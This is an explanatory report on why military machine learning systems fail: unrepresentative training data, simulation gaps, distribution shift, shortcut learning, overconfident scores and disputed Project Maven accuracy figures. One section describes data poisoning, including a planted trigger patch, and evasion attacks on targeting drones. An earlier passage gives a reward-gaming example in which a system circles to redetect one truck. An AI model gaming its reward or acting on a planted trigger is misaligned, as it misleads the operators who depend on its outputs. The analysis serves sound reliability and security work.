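# Reliability of machine learning for military use: authentic learning environments and trustworthy training data

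## What do a learning environment and training data have to do with whether a military system works?

Machine learning is a way of making software without writing out the rules of the task. Developers supply examples, or a place to practise, and an algorithm adjusts the software until it performs well on them. Armed forces use machine learning to recognise targets, analyse images, fly aircraft and advise commanders. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) lists 26 such systems from public records up to 2024. They include Project Maven, a US programme for targeting and command, and the Lancet, a Russian drone that crashes into its target and can reportedly select it without human help.

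How a military machine learning system behaves in the field depends on the data and environment it learned from. According to *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance that the US National Security Agency issued with allied agencies, models learn their decision logic from data, so anyone who can manipulate the data can manipulate that logic. A system can also fail without any tampering, because its training data or learning environment did not resemble the conditions in which it was used.

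### Learning from labelled examples

In supervised learning the examples come with answers. These examples are the training data: photographs, say, each with a label such as "tank" or "truck" that a person has attached. The model is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers, its parameters, often millions of them. During training an algorithm feeds in a picture, compares the model's answer with the label, computes a penalty for the difference (the loss) and nudges the parameters in whatever direction makes the penalty smaller. It then does the same for the next picture, and goes through the whole collection many times. In symbols, it searches for the parameters *w* that minimise

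(1/n) Σ L(f(xᵢ, w), yᵢ)

where xᵢ is the i-th of n images, yᵢ its label, f(xᵢ, w) the model's answer and L the loss. The world enters this formula only through the x's and the y's. If every tank in the collection stands in snow and nothing else does, a model that responds to snow scores as well as one that responds to tanks, and nothing in the arithmetic favours the latter.

Training produces a file of numbers, which nobody can check the way engineers check older software. If a program contains the rule "call anything hot and longer than six metres a vehicle", an engineer can read the rule and work out when it will go wrong. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Dutch research organisation TNO, makes the comparison with failure modes and effects analysis, a standard method in which engineers ask how each part of a system might fail and with what result.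 The method suits systems whose behaviour somebody has spelled out. In a learned model, the boundary between "tank" and "truck" is implicit in the parameters, and the possible inputs are practically endless, since even a colour image 640 pixels square holds about 1.2 million separate values. Testers therefore resort to observing what the model does with a finite set of pictures.

### Learning by trial and error

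For some tasks, nobody can label every correct action in advance. In an air battle, for example, nobody can specify the correct movement of the controls at every instant. Developers train systems for such tasks with reinforcement learning, in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, describes the cycle that most of these methods share. The agent observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action, then observes the new state and receives a reward that indicates how well it is doing, such as +1 for keeping clear of an obstacle or −1 for hitting it. Over many rounds, the agent adjusts its policy, the mapping from what it observes to what it does, to collect as much total reward as possible. The policy is usually a neural network, so it is no easier to interpret than an image classifier.

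A learning environment is the surroundings in which a system learns by trial and error. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, defines the environment as everything external to the agent that responds to its actions. The agent therefore has no other source of experience. For weapons and aircraft, the environment is mostly a simulator, because a system makes many mistakes when it learns this way.

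Centaur, an agent from the German company Helsing, gained all its air combat experience by fighting itself in simulation. Defense News (2025) reported that in late May 2025 it controlled a Gripen E fighter's manoeuvres on three test flights over the Baltic Sea and recommended missile shots at another Gripen. A Helsing vice president estimated in European Security & Defence (2025) that the agent on those flights had the equivalent of about 50 pilot-years of experience, accumulated in a few hours. Helsing's own estimate is decades of virtual air combat in as little as 24 hours. If a simulated missile turns less tightly than a real one, the agent will have practised dodging a missile that is easier to evade, and its training scores will not show the error. Engineers call the resulting loss of performance the simulation gap.

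The reward can be wrong too. In *AI and International Security*, a 2023 report for the UN's disarmament research institute, Puscas imagines a system that is rewarded for each military truck it detects. The system may learn that it gets the most reward by circling one small area and detecting the same truck over and over.

### One detector, from the world to the battlefield

A drone that has to find vehicles can use an object detector, a model that draws a box around each object it finds in an image and names its class. As *AutoDetect* (Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues, 2025) points out, a detector has to both locate and classify objects, so it can fail in more ways than a classifier can. It may name the wrong class, put the box in the wrong place, report objects that are not there, or miss an object entirely.

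In *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026), a group of European research institutes and arms manufacturers tested eight families of detectors, all trained on civilian images, on 3,316 frames of military footage. The detectors performed poorly even without deliberate tampering. Following a detector from start to finish shows where problems can arise.

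Training data depends first on what is in front of the camera. The group's footage came from a military site in France and a testing facility in Norway. It included Soviet-designed tanks such as the T-72, with some snow, rain and trees in the way. All the aerial footage came from France and all the ground footage from Norway, so a difference in results between air and ground might be due to the different landscapes.

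The sensor then turns the scene into pixels, and a tank seen from high up may occupy fewer than 32 by 32 of them. The type of camera matters as well. Shuvo, Panth and colleagues (2026) note in *Comparative Analysis of Military Detection Using Drone Imagery Across Multiple Visual Spectrums* that KIIT-MiTA, a collection of military scenes from drones, leaves out thermal and night-time images, so a detector trained only on it has no night-time examples to learn from.

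The next step is to assemble a dataset, and people use what they can get. *Self-Supervised Real-Time Tracking of Military Vehicles in Low-FPS UAV Footage* (2025) uses 18,421 frames collected from Telegram, X and YouTube. This is real war footage, which makes it valuable, but somebody chose to publish it, presumably because it showed something worth seeing. Most of the detectors in the European test were first trained on COCO, a collection of 328,000 everyday photographs whose classes include apples, clocks and suitcases. Outsiders could also easily slip in altered pictures at this stage, since nobody inspects collections of that size by hand.

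People who label images have to decide what counts as part of the object. The annotators of the European footage included a tank's gun barrel in the box, while detectors trained without images of tanks drew the box around the hull. The usual measure of agreement is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. If the hull fills 70% of the annotators' box and the detector outlines it perfectly, the score is 0.7. That is a hit under a lenient rule that requires 0.5, but the common stricter measure averages over ten thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, and the box misses at five of them. Liezenga and colleagues reasonably doubt that a soldier would care about the difference. Labels can also be wrong, as when an annotator mistakes a decoy for a tank. Breaking Defense reported that Deborah Frincke, then the NSA's research director, argued for this reason that data scientists need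 to work with people who can recognize camouflaged equipment.

Further training can improve a detector on one kind of footage and make it worse on another. The group trained its detectors further on VisDrone, a set of drone images of Chinese cities and suburbs, hoping that practice with the view from above would carry over to military footage. For the largest version of RT-DETR, the best performer overall, average precision on the military footage from the air rose from 18.7% to 25.8%, but on footage from the ground it fell from 29.7% to 21.9%. (Average precision is high only if a detector finds most of the real objects and raises few false alarms; these figures use the lenient rule.)

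A detector's test score depends heavily on what the test images contain. Before the extra training, every detector scored at least 58% on people who covered more than 96 by 96 pixels, even by the stricter measure. None scored above 10% on small objects seen from the air, which are mostly what a drone has to detect. The best result over all the footage was 29.3% by the lenient measure, even though the researchers had made the task easier by merging tanks, vans and cars into a single class, "vehicle". They conclude that training on military data remains crucial. That conclusion seems hard to avoid, although they did not train a detector on such data for comparison.

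Once a system is in use, its accuracy can depend on the quality of the data it receives. Alblas and colleagues tested a general-purpose image classifier on images of vehicles cropped from three public videos from Ukraine. It identified 81% correctly in one video, 88% in another and 45% in the third. They attributed the difference to video quality. The sample was small, at 289 cropped images, but the model and the war were the same throughout, and a commander who had seen only the two better results would have trusted the classifier far too much.

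### Authenticity, integrity and representativeness

Three different properties are at stake in all this, and people often run them together under "good data".

Data are representative when they cover the places, seasons, sensors and objects the system will meet, in suitable proportions. One snowy picture in ten thousand is not enough to cover snow. *A Review of Vision-Based Vehicle Detection for UAV-Based Traffic Monitoring* (2026) finds that the available annotated drone data rarely show heavy rain, fog, snow or night, and notes that the widely used Stanford Drone Dataset comes from a single university campus.

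Data integrity means that nobody has altered, added or removed data without authorisation. US intelligence agencies use the word more broadly, to include trust in where the data came from. It helps to treat that separately as provenance, the record of where data originated and who has handled or changed them.

A learning environment is authentic if it is what its suppliers claim it to be and behaves like the part of the world it represents. For example, a simulator of a mountain valley is authentic if it is based on a survey of that valley and its wind and radar echoes behave as they do there. A simulator that has not been altered since it left the factory but simulates the wind incorrectly has integrity but is not authentic.

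For the drone's detector, integrity and representativeness combine in four ways:

| | Representative data | Unrepresentative data |
|---|---|---|
| **Integrity intact** | Drone images of the right vehicles in the intended region, through all seasons, with correct labels | Genuine, correctly labelled pictures of city traffic, for a detector that must find tanks in snow |
| **Integrity broken** | The same regional images after an intruder has relabelled some of the tanks as civilian trucks | The city pictures, with an intruder's false labels on top |

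Checking that training data is trustworthy does little to show that the learning environment is authentic, and vice versa. A cryptographic checksum, a short code computed from a file that changes if anyone alters the file, can show that a dataset is exactly as its makers left it, but not whether it includes any images of snow. A clean record of origin also doesn't make a picture truthful. The NSA guidance acknowledges this limit for content credentials, which are tamper-resistant notes on a file's history. The two aims also conflict somewhat, because wide coverage usually means taking data from many sources, and every additional source is one more party to trust.

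### Corrupting the lesson, deceiving the graduate

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, sorts attacks on machine learning systems by when they happen. During training, an attacker may control some of the data or labels, which is called data poisoning. Evasion happens once the model is in use, when an attacker alters its inputs.

Puscas compares two invented scenarios in which an armed drone is hunting a convoy of military vehicles. In the first, a saboteur changes which vehicles count as "enemy" in the training dataset, so the drone reports civilian buses as military vehicles and its operators, seeing a high confidence score, approve the strike. In the second, the saboteur cannot reach the dataset and instead paints military insignia on buses and odd markings on the real targets. The drone makes much the same mistake in both. But the saboteur has to repaint each vehicle separately, and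 the operators in the scenario notice the repainting, whereas corrupted training data affects every copy of the model.

Camouflage deceives a system during use, as do false satellite-navigation signals, which give a sound system the wrong position. The subject here is corruption during training, though the two can overlap. An attacker may poison the training data so that the model later reacts to a particular patch on a tank. This counts as a training-time attack because the patch would not have the planted effect without the earlier corruption. The distinction is even less clear for systems that keep learning after deployment, since whatever an enemy shows them becomes training data.

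### What is peculiar to war

Civilian developers also have unrepresentative data, but they can usually collect more. Military developers often have "only small and sensitive datasets" (*Class-specific diffusion models improve military object detection in a low-data domain*, 2026), because the scenes are rare, the equipment is restricted and public sources offer little variety. For example, MilCivVeh, which Liezenga and colleagues built from public sources for their *AutoDetect* study, has 1,456 images in three classes. In peacetime, developers also have few chances to find out what their data lacks. Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe a weapon whose original training included tropical terrain, but which does worse in the tropics because its makers tested it only in temperate Europe and kept tuning it for conditions there.

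Secrecy makes the shortage worse. Only partners in the project that recorded the European footage have access to it. This ensures that no publicly available model can have been trained on the test footage, but it leaves everyone else to rely on civilian datasets and ready-made models, often knowing little about what went into them. That reliance gives attackers an opportunity to poison the data.

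Unlike fog, an enemy will study a detector's weak points. In 1999 Serbian troops put pans of warm water in their decoys to fool NATO's infrared sensors. No machine learning was involved, but a learned system gives an enemy something new to study, its training data, and if the dataset is public, the enemy doesn't have to break in to get it. "If I know your data, I can create ways to fake out your system," Brian Sadler of the US Army Research Laboratory told Breaking Defense. An opponent who knows that a detector was never trained on snow, or on tanks under netting, has a good reason to fight in snow and cover its tanks with netting.

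## Why does a system that passed its tests fail in conditions it did not learn from?

A detector with no snow in its training data can still earn an excellent test score, because the score is an average over whatever pictures the testers happened to use. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, give the standard way of writing this down. They describe a set of conditions, which they call a domain, by a probability distribution D over inputs (how often each kind of picture turns up) and a rule f that gives the right answer for each input. The error of a model h in that domain is

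ε(h) = E |h(x) − f(x)|, averaged over inputs x drawn from D

For a yes-or-no question, |h(x) − f(x)| is 1 when the model is wrong and 0 when it is right, so the average is the share of pictures drawn from D that the model gets wrong. With a different D, the same model can have a different error.

Suppose a detector is right on 95% of desert images and 40% of snow images, and the test set is 95% desert. The reported accuracy is

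0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.40 = 0.92

An army then takes the detector to a northern winter, where 80% of the images show snow:

0.20 × 0.95 + 0.80 × 0.40 = 0.51

Both figures are correct. Adding a million test images with the same mix would only make the 92% estimate more precise.

A team that judges its progress by the average test score will also focus on the desert, even though improving the detector in snow would help the winter deployment more. If the developers raised the detector's accuracy in snow from 40% to 80%, its test score would rise by 2 points and its accuracy in the deployment by 32. If they instead raised its accuracy in the desert from 95% to 98%, the test score would rise by almost 3 points and the deployed accuracy by 0.6.

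Testers can guard against this by reporting accuracy separately for each condition, provided they have enough pictures of each. A test set of 1,000 images with this mix contains 50 of snow. With so few, a measured accuracy of 40% is compatible with a true accuracy of about 26% to 54%. Testers also cannot report accuracy for a condition they have no pictures of.

### Three things that can change

Distribution shift is any difference between the conditions a model learned from and those in which it is used. Moving from desert to snow changes the pictures. The mix of objects or the meaning of the labels can also change, and each kind of change needs a different remedy. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) gives compact definitions, with p for probabilities in training and q for those in use.

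In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes, so q(x) ≠ p(x), but the right answer for any given input stays the same, so q(y | x) = p(y | x). *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model that learned from daytime images and then has to work at night. Contrast and brightness are different at night, but the correct label for a tank is the same.

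In label shift, also called prior probability shift, the classes become more or less common (q(y) ≠ p(y)), but each class looks the same as before (q(x | y) = p(x | y)). This can make a classifier's detections much less reliable. For example, suppose a classifier recognises 90% of tanks and mistakes 5% of trucks for tanks. On a test set of 500 tanks and 500 trucks, it labels 450 tanks and 25 trucks as tanks, so 95% of its tank labels are right. On a road with 10 tanks and 990 trucks, it labels 9 tanks and about 50 trucks as tanks, so only 15% of its tank labels are right. Yet its overall accuracy rises from 92.5% to about 95%, because nearly every vehicle on the road is a truck and it classifies trucks correctly more often than tanks.

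In concept shift, the correct label for an input changes (q(y | x) ≠ p(y | x)) while the distribution of inputs stays the same (q(x) = p(x)). This can happen when a class, such as "hostile", depends on the observer's point of view. Russia and Ukraine both operate T-72 tanks, so the same photograph of one can be correctly labeled hostile by one army and friendly by the other.

Real deployments tend to combine all three. When US forces began using Project Maven's algorithms to support Ukraine, they faced snow, far more tanks than before, and wrecked tanks with their turrets blown off, which an analyst assessing damage must distinguish from working ones. Engineers can often correct for a change in frequencies alone by adjusting how readily the model reports each class, but if the meanings have changed, someone has to label new examples. Engineers can tell from unlabelled pictures of the new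 place that the inputs look different, but not whether the right answers have changed.

### What theory can guarantee

It would be useful to have a guarantee that covers the new conditions before anyone has collected labels there. Ben-David and colleagues proved one for yes-or-no classification. Let S be the training domain (the source) and T the domain of use (the target). Then, leaving out a term that allows for having only a finite sample of pictures,

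ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ

The first term on the right is the model's error in the training domain, which ordinary testing estimates.

The middle term measures how much the two domains differ in ways that a family of models, such as all networks of a certain design, could respond to. Any two models in the family disagree on some fraction of the pictures from S and some fraction of the pictures from T. Half of d is the largest gap between those two fractions for any pair in the family, so it lies between 0 and 1. Measuring it requires no labels. One way to approximate it is to train a classifier to tell source pictures from target pictures. The better the classifier does, the larger the divergence.

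The last term, λ, is the lowest combined error on S and T that any model in the family can achieve. If λ is large, no model in the family does well on both, so one trained to do well on S will do poorly on T.

The proof compares h with the best joint model, h*. In the domain of use, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or the two disagree. Their rate of disagreement there is at most ½d higher than in the training domain, where they can disagree only if at least one of them is wrong. Combining these limits gives the bound.

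A detector trained in the desert and used in snow has an error rate of 5% in the desert. Any decent network can tell sand from snow, so half the divergence is close to 1. The theorem therefore limits the error rate in snow to about 105% plus λ. The true figure in the example was 60%, so the guarantee holds, but it is useless because an error rate cannot exceed 100% anyway.

The divergence reflects the worst pair of models in the family, however little they resemble the one in use. λ is a bigger problem because nobody can estimate it without labelled pictures from the target domain, and an army that had enough of those could test the model on them directly. Breitholtz and Johansson (2023), in *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks*, add that the divergence is intractable to compute for neural networks. Approximations give a value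 that is too low, so a guarantee based on them may understate the risk. They reviewed 25 published bounds of this kind and found that none of the original papers had computed the value of the whole bound.

They then computed four bounds themselves, on handwritten digits and on chest X-rays. In their plain form, all four exceeded 100% error. Some became informative after the researchers used part of the training data to set a starting point for the network and measured how far it moved from there during further training. The tightest bound that needs no target labels uses importance weighting, which counts each source example according to how much more common its kind is in use than in the source data. In the desert example, each snow picture in the test set would count 16 times (80% divided by 5%), and the weighted accuracy would be the correct 51%.

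This works only if the right answer for a given input has not changed and every kind of input met in use had some chance of appearing in training. Breitholtz and Johansson built their tasks so that both conditions held. A detector with no snow in its training data does not meet the second condition, because there are no snow pictures to count 16 times.

Theorists are still working on that case. Some later bounds replace λ with a direct comparison of the right answers in the two domains. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, show that this comparison has no definite value when use includes inputs that never occur in training, because the training domain has no right answers for them. Their bound instead pairs training inputs with nearby inputs from use and compares the answers within each pair. This is progress because researchers can estimate the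 bound from samples, but they need labels from both domains. The bound also grows with how much a small change in input can change the model's output, which in neural networks can be a lot. A military buyer still has no theorem that can certify a detector for a place from which nobody has labelled data.

### Learning the background

One common reason accuracy falls so far is shortcut learning, in which a model relies on something that accompanies the object in the training data, such as the ground it stands on. Such a model may miss a tank in snow, even though the tank's gun and tracks are the same.

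The digit experiment by Breitholtz and Johansson shows how strong such a coincidence can be. They mixed plain digits with digits printed over patches of photographs, and trained networks to separate low digits (0 to 4) from high ones (5 to 9). In the training domain, the share of patterned images rose steadily from 0 to 9. The target domain consisted of the leftover images, so the relation was reversed. Given equal numbers of each digit and each style, a rule that ignored the digit and labelled every patterned image "high" and every plain one "low" would be right about 71% of the time in the training domain. In the target domain it would be right 29% of the time, much worse than guessing.

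An ordinary test doesn't catch this, because developers usually take the test pictures from the same collection as the training pictures, and both contain the same coincidence. The risk is greater with aerial images, which can be almost entirely background. A tank that covers 32 by 32 pixels takes up a quarter of 1% of an image 640 pixels square. Testers have to remove the coincidence on purpose to find out what a model relies on, for example by placing the same vehicles on different ground.

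Evidence of shortcuts in military systems is thin. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a 2026 book on Project Maven, told The Wire China in June 2026 that algorithms that had become good enough in desert conditions fell to 30% accuracy or lower in the Philippines. The background there was largely green, which fits the shortcut explanation. But Manson added that the objects were different too, so the algorithms might have failed on them even in a desert.

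### Why confidence stays high

Most classifiers give each answer a score that operators read as confidence. Because of how the model computes this score, it often doesn't drop in unfamiliar conditions, so operators can't rely on it as a warning.

A typical classifier computes a raw score for each class, raises e to the power of each score, and divides each result by their sum, so the final numbers add up to 1. With two classes, scores of 5.2 for "missile" and 3.0 for "truck" give 90% for "missile". Scores of −3.0 and −5.2 also give 90%, though both are low, because only the difference between the scores matters. The percentage measures how much better one label fits than the other, so a picture that resembles neither can still get a high one.

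Training also pushes confidence scores up. The usual penalty for an answer is −log p, where p is the confidence placed on the correct label. The penalty is 0.69 at 50% confidence, 0.11 at 90% and 0.01 at 99%, so the algorithm keeps widening the gap between the correct label's score and the others long after the answers are right. Engineers can correct the resulting overconfidence by adjusting the scores so that about 90% of answers given with 90% confidence are right. But this correction also relies on an average over a distribution of inputs, so it can fail in snow just as the accuracy did. Separate software designed to detect unfamiliar inputs can help, within limits.

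Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields* describes an October 2020 video demonstration in which an executive of a military sensor company boasted that a targeting algorithm could tell military vehicles from civilian ones. In the same video, the algorithm marked a tree and a person walking through a car park as identical targets. Soldiers have no reason to watch for a mistake like that unless testing has revealed it.

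### The Air Force's missile detector

*This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, published by Defense One in December 2021, describes the best-known military case of misplaced confidence. Major General Daniel Simpson, then assistant deputy chief of staff for intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance, had spoken in a talk about an experimental target-recognition program. It performed well on data from a sensor that viewed the ground at a slant and searched for one surface-to-surface missile. Then it received data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead. Simpson said the program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time", although its own estimate was 90%. He blamed the training data.

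The reported failure is easy to believe, since an officer gains little by inventing a failure in his own service's program. The two percentages are much weaker evidence. Simpson gave them in spoken remarks, with a "maybe", and Defense One's report doesn't give the number of images or define accuracy. It is unclear whether the 25% counts missed missiles, false alarms or both, or how anyone arrived at the 90%. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so no one can tell which change caused the failure. In 2026 Air Force Times overstated the result by giving the 25% as accuracy "in real conditions", although Defense One had described a test.

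### Project Maven in the snow

Bloomberg published the other much-quoted figures in 2024. They compare Project Maven's algorithms with human analysts: 84% for the humans, about 60% for Maven, and 30% for Maven in snow. York (2024), in *NYT: Project Maven AI having mixed results on Ukraine's battlefields*, repeated them for the Kyiv Independent that April. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, from the newsletter of the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives only the 84% and the 60%, and the Brennan Center's *The Military's Use of AI, Explained* (2026) only the 60% and the 30%. The retellings don't agree on what Maven's numbers measured:

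| | The 60% figure | The lower figure |
|---|---|---|
| York | Tanks, from various types of imagery | 30% in snow |
| *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting* | Objects, "in tests" | A drop outside deserts, with no number |
| Air Force Times | Objects, overall | Below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility |
| Brennan Center | Tanks in good weather | 30% in snow |

If 60% is an overall figure that includes some snow, Maven's accuracy in good weather was higher than 60%, and the drop in snow was larger than it looks.

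The figures probably come from the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which used Maven heavily. Manson said in an interview that a visit to the corps and an unclassified demonstration there preceded the original magazine article (Hendrix, 2026, *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*). Air Force Times calls the numbers Pentagon data. None of the retellings gives the number of images, the time the analysts had, or whether people and software worked on the same pictures. Outsiders can't easily check because the programme has been exempt from freedom of information requests for years (Kraus, 2026, *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*). Manson also told The Wire China that Maven's team struggled to measure accuracy, partly because it had no baseline for humans. She may have meant an earlier period, but her remark is a reason not to rely on the gap between 84% and 60%.

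The evidence also lacks a figure for the analysts' accuracy in snow, which hides things from people too. If their accuracy also halved, the system's fall from 60% to 30% would mostly reflect harder pictures, and better training data would help only to a limited extent.

Manson's later reporting suggests that the training data was a large part of the problem. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), she says that early in the war the algorithms were not adapted to Ukraine, snow or tanks. She told The Wire China that detection scores fell to between 10% and 30%. The Americans then gathered new satellite images, including pictures of the Russian column on the road to Kyiv, and had their suppliers retrain the algorithms, after which the scores began to recover. Retraining could hardly have helped if the images had been unreadable. However, the Americans also added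 satellite coverage at the same time, so better images may explain part of the recovery. Manson doesn't give the scores after retraining, and she says that retraining took time, which an army may not have in the first days of a war.

Other figures published in 2026 are no better supported. Kraus, citing Manson's book, reports that Maven's early detections in Somalia were wrong more than half the time. Ihor Matviyuk, director of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Air Force Times that automatic targeting captures less than half of targets because they are camouflaged. No published test supports any of these figures, and in that respect the small study of Ukrainian videos by Alblas and colleagues is better evidence.

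Project Maven has since tried to collect the data before the war. In 2023 it began gathering images of Chinese vessels on a large scale, and its algorithms can now sometimes recognise a Chinese destroyer. Manson told The Wire China that accuracy is still lower than anyone would want. Some of the drone boats meant to use the algorithms have a single camera, and a drop of sea spray on the lens can interrupt the tracking.

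## How can geospatial data be unrepresentative, and how much does it matter?

Geospatial data describe particular places on the Earth, and include satellite images, maps and measurements of terrain height. Armed forces have a great deal of them. According to a guide from the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), the agency shares 1.4 million unclassified images with companies and universities. *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*, an NGA web page about its work on Project Maven and other programmes, mentions a plan to spend more than $700 million on labelling such images.

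A collection of that size can still be a poor sample of the world. Satellites with cameras sharp enough to show vehicles mostly photograph the airfields, ports and war zones that their customers request. An army that has to fight in a place that attracted no interest a year earlier may find only a handful of images, all taken during the same cloudless week.

### Place, season and sensor

Ordinary cameras can't photograph the ground through cloud, and people who assemble datasets usually throw the cloudy pictures away. In a country with a wet and a dry season, that leaves mostly dry-season pictures, with low rivers and dusty roads. The dataset may cover every square kilometre of the country and still contain almost nothing from the wet season.

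Seasons change the length of shadows as well as the colour of the ground. In Kyiv the midday sun is about 63 degrees above the horizon in late June and 16 degrees in late December, so a vehicle 3 metres high casts a noon shadow of about 1.5 metres in summer and 10 metres in winter. From above, the shadow is often easier to see than the vehicle. A detector trained on summer images has therefore learned shadows that are too short for winter, even when there is no snow.

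Deserts also differ from one another and change over time, so a model trained on data from one desert in one month can do badly in another. Newswav's *‘We want to use it for everything’* cites US officials who told Bloomberg that Maven's accuracy can drop below 30% in desert like that of western Iraq, where the weather can change the landscape abruptly. That number is no more certain than the other Maven figures, but the explanation is plausible.

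The type of sensor matters at least as much as the place. Radar satellites, which bounce radio waves off the ground, work at night and in almost any weather, so they are attractive in a northern winter. But a radar image has no natural colour, and a metal vehicle appears in it as a cluster of bright points. An infrared image records radiation outside the visible range, including heat. There is no reason to expect a detector trained on colour photographs to work on either kind of image.

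Differences between two cameras of the same kind can also cause problems. A tank 7 metres long and 3.5 metres wide fills about 270 pixels if each pixel covers a 30-centimetre square of ground, but fewer than three if each covers a 3-metre square, and training cannot recover its outline from so few. Developers sometimes shrink sharp images to imitate a coarser camera, which reproduces the loss of detail but not the coarser camera's noise or colours.

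Viewing angle also affects what an image shows. A satellite pointed straight down records roofs, while one pointed 30 degrees to the side also records walls and makes the top of a 20-metre building appear about 11.5 metres away from its base. At 30 centimetres per pixel, that is a shift of about 38 pixels, enough to hide a vehicle parked in the street behind or to put the roof outside the building's outline on a map.

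### Buildings, rare objects and labels

Suppose a model learned to recognise schools from pictures of North America, where many have running tracks and large car parks. In a town where schools are plain walled compounds, most of the features it learned would be missing. It might also mistake the local barracks for a school if the barracks is a walled compound too, and training it on more pictures of North American schools wouldn't help.

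Rare objects cause a different problem, because random sampling can miss them. If a certain missile launcher appears in one image out of 10,000, a collection of 50,000 images will contain about five. Developers who set aside a random tenth of the collection for testing then have a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of getting no launchers in the test set. In that case, their overall score will look fine but won't measure performance on launchers. The usual remedy is to deliberately collect images of the rare object, but this makes it far more common in the training data than in reality, a label shift that engineers then have to correct.

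The accuracy of labels depends partly on how well annotators know the region. Someone who has never been there may mistake a grain store for a fuel depot, or a walled farm for a military post. Using the majority answer from more annotators removes careless errors, but not mistakes they would all make. This is a reason for caution about very large labelling contracts, since it is easier to buy more labels than local knowledge. NGA's objectives do include more feedback from its analysts to its models.

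Maps are also ambiguous where they are blank, because either nothing is there or nobody has surveyed the area. Developers often get cheap labels for satellite images by laying a map over them. Where the map omits a village, the training data label its houses as bare ground, and the model learns to make the same mistake.

### Neighbours in the test set

Places close together tend to look alike, which statisticians call spatial autocorrelation, and this can make a poor model look good. Suppose developers cut a large satellite image into square tiles, train a model on a random 80% of them and test it on the rest. A tile in the middle of the image has eight neighbours, and the chance that none of them is in the training data is 0.2⁸, or about 1 in 390,000. Almost every test tile therefore borders a training tile with the same soil and light, and perhaps the other half of the same car park, so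 the model can score well by memorising the neighbouring tile.

Researchers can measure how far the resemblance reaches. They take many pairs of places a distance *h* apart and compute half the average squared difference between their values *z*:

γ(h) = ½ × average of (z(s) − z(s + h))²

The result is small for close neighbours and grows with distance until it levels off. Beyond that distance, the value at one place no longer helps predict the value at the other.

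*Spatial validation reveals poor predictive performance of large-scale ecological mapping models* (Ploton, Mortier and colleagues, 2020) showed how much this can inflate a test score. The study was a civilian one, on the biomass, or weight of the trees, in central Africa's forests. Two widely used maps of tropical biomass showed opposite patterns in that region, even though both came from models with high reported accuracy. The researchers suspected that the way the models were tested had overstated their accuracy.

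The study used unusually good data from forest inventories covering 11.8 million trees in five countries. It converted these into about 60,000 squares of forest, each 1 kilometre across and with a known biomass. It then trained a random forest (a model that averages the predictions of many decision trees) to predict a square's biomass from nine satellite measurements and 27 climate and terrain variables.

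They scored it with R², which compares the model's squared errors with those of somebody who always answers with the average:

R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

Here y is the true value, ŷ the prediction and ȳ the average. A perfect model scores 1, and a model that predicts no better than the average scores 0. The researchers tested the same kind of model in two ways. In the usual test, they held out a random tenth of the squares, trained on the rest, and repeated this until every square had been held out. In the second, they grouped the squares into 44 clusters, each up to 150 kilometres across, and held out whole clusters.

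| | R² | Typical error, tonnes per hectare |
|---|---|---|
| Random squares held out | 0.53 | 56.5 |
| Whole clusters held out | 0.14 | 77.5 |
| Always answering with the average | about 0 | 82 |

By the ordinary test, the model explains more than half of the variation in biomass. By the other, it is barely worth having.

In a third experiment, the researchers took each of 1,000 test squares, removed all training squares within a certain distance of it, and trained the model again. R² was about 0.50 with nothing removed, about 0.15 when the nearest training square was some 50 kilometres away, and practically zero beyond 100 kilometres. This fits the biomass itself, which was similar in squares up to about 120 kilometres apart. A model given only each square's map coordinates, and no satellite data, did about as well at every distance. So the first model had probably got its score by learning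 roughly where the heavy forests were, and had learned very little about how forests look from space.

A common check is to look for spatial patterns in a model's errors. Ploton and colleagues found none after the random test, because the model had absorbed the pattern into its predictions. A team that ran this check would have been wrongly reassured.

A military detector won't necessarily do as badly as the forest model. Satellites measure biomass in dense forest poorly, whereas a tank in Poland looks much like a tank in Portugal, so what a vehicle detector learns in one place can help it in another. The forest study shows that a random split can hide a complete failure, but its figures should not be applied to tanks.

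Some statisticians also object that holding out whole regions has no basis in sampling theory. They agree that the ordinary random split is deficient when the data come in clusters, but argue that a map's accuracy should be measured by visiting a random sample of places across the mapped area. This seems right for a forestry ministry checking the accuracy of its national map. If its surveyed plots are 5 kilometres apart, holding out blocks 150 kilometres wide would be too harsh a test. But an army can't send surveyors to random points in enemy territory. It also needs to know whether a model trained in one region will work in another, and holding out whole regions is the closest available imitation of that situation.

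### Unseen regions and new satellites

The best-known test of distribution shift in satellite images is FMoW-WILDS, part of the *WILDS* collection (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2021). It is now mostly of historical interest, but its main result still matters. A model must classify the use of a building or piece of land into one of 62 categories, such as airport or school. It learns from images taken before 2013 and is tested on images from 2016 onwards.

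A standard neural network correctly classified 53.0% of images taken after the training years, but only 32.3% of those from Africa, the worst region. Africa supplied only 1,582 of the 76,863 training images, about 2%. This shortage can't fully explain the low score, because the network scored at least 58.3% in every region on other images from the training years. The sparse data were therefore good enough until the places changed. A buyer who checked only the regional scores for the training years, or only the overall score on later images, would have missed most of the problem.

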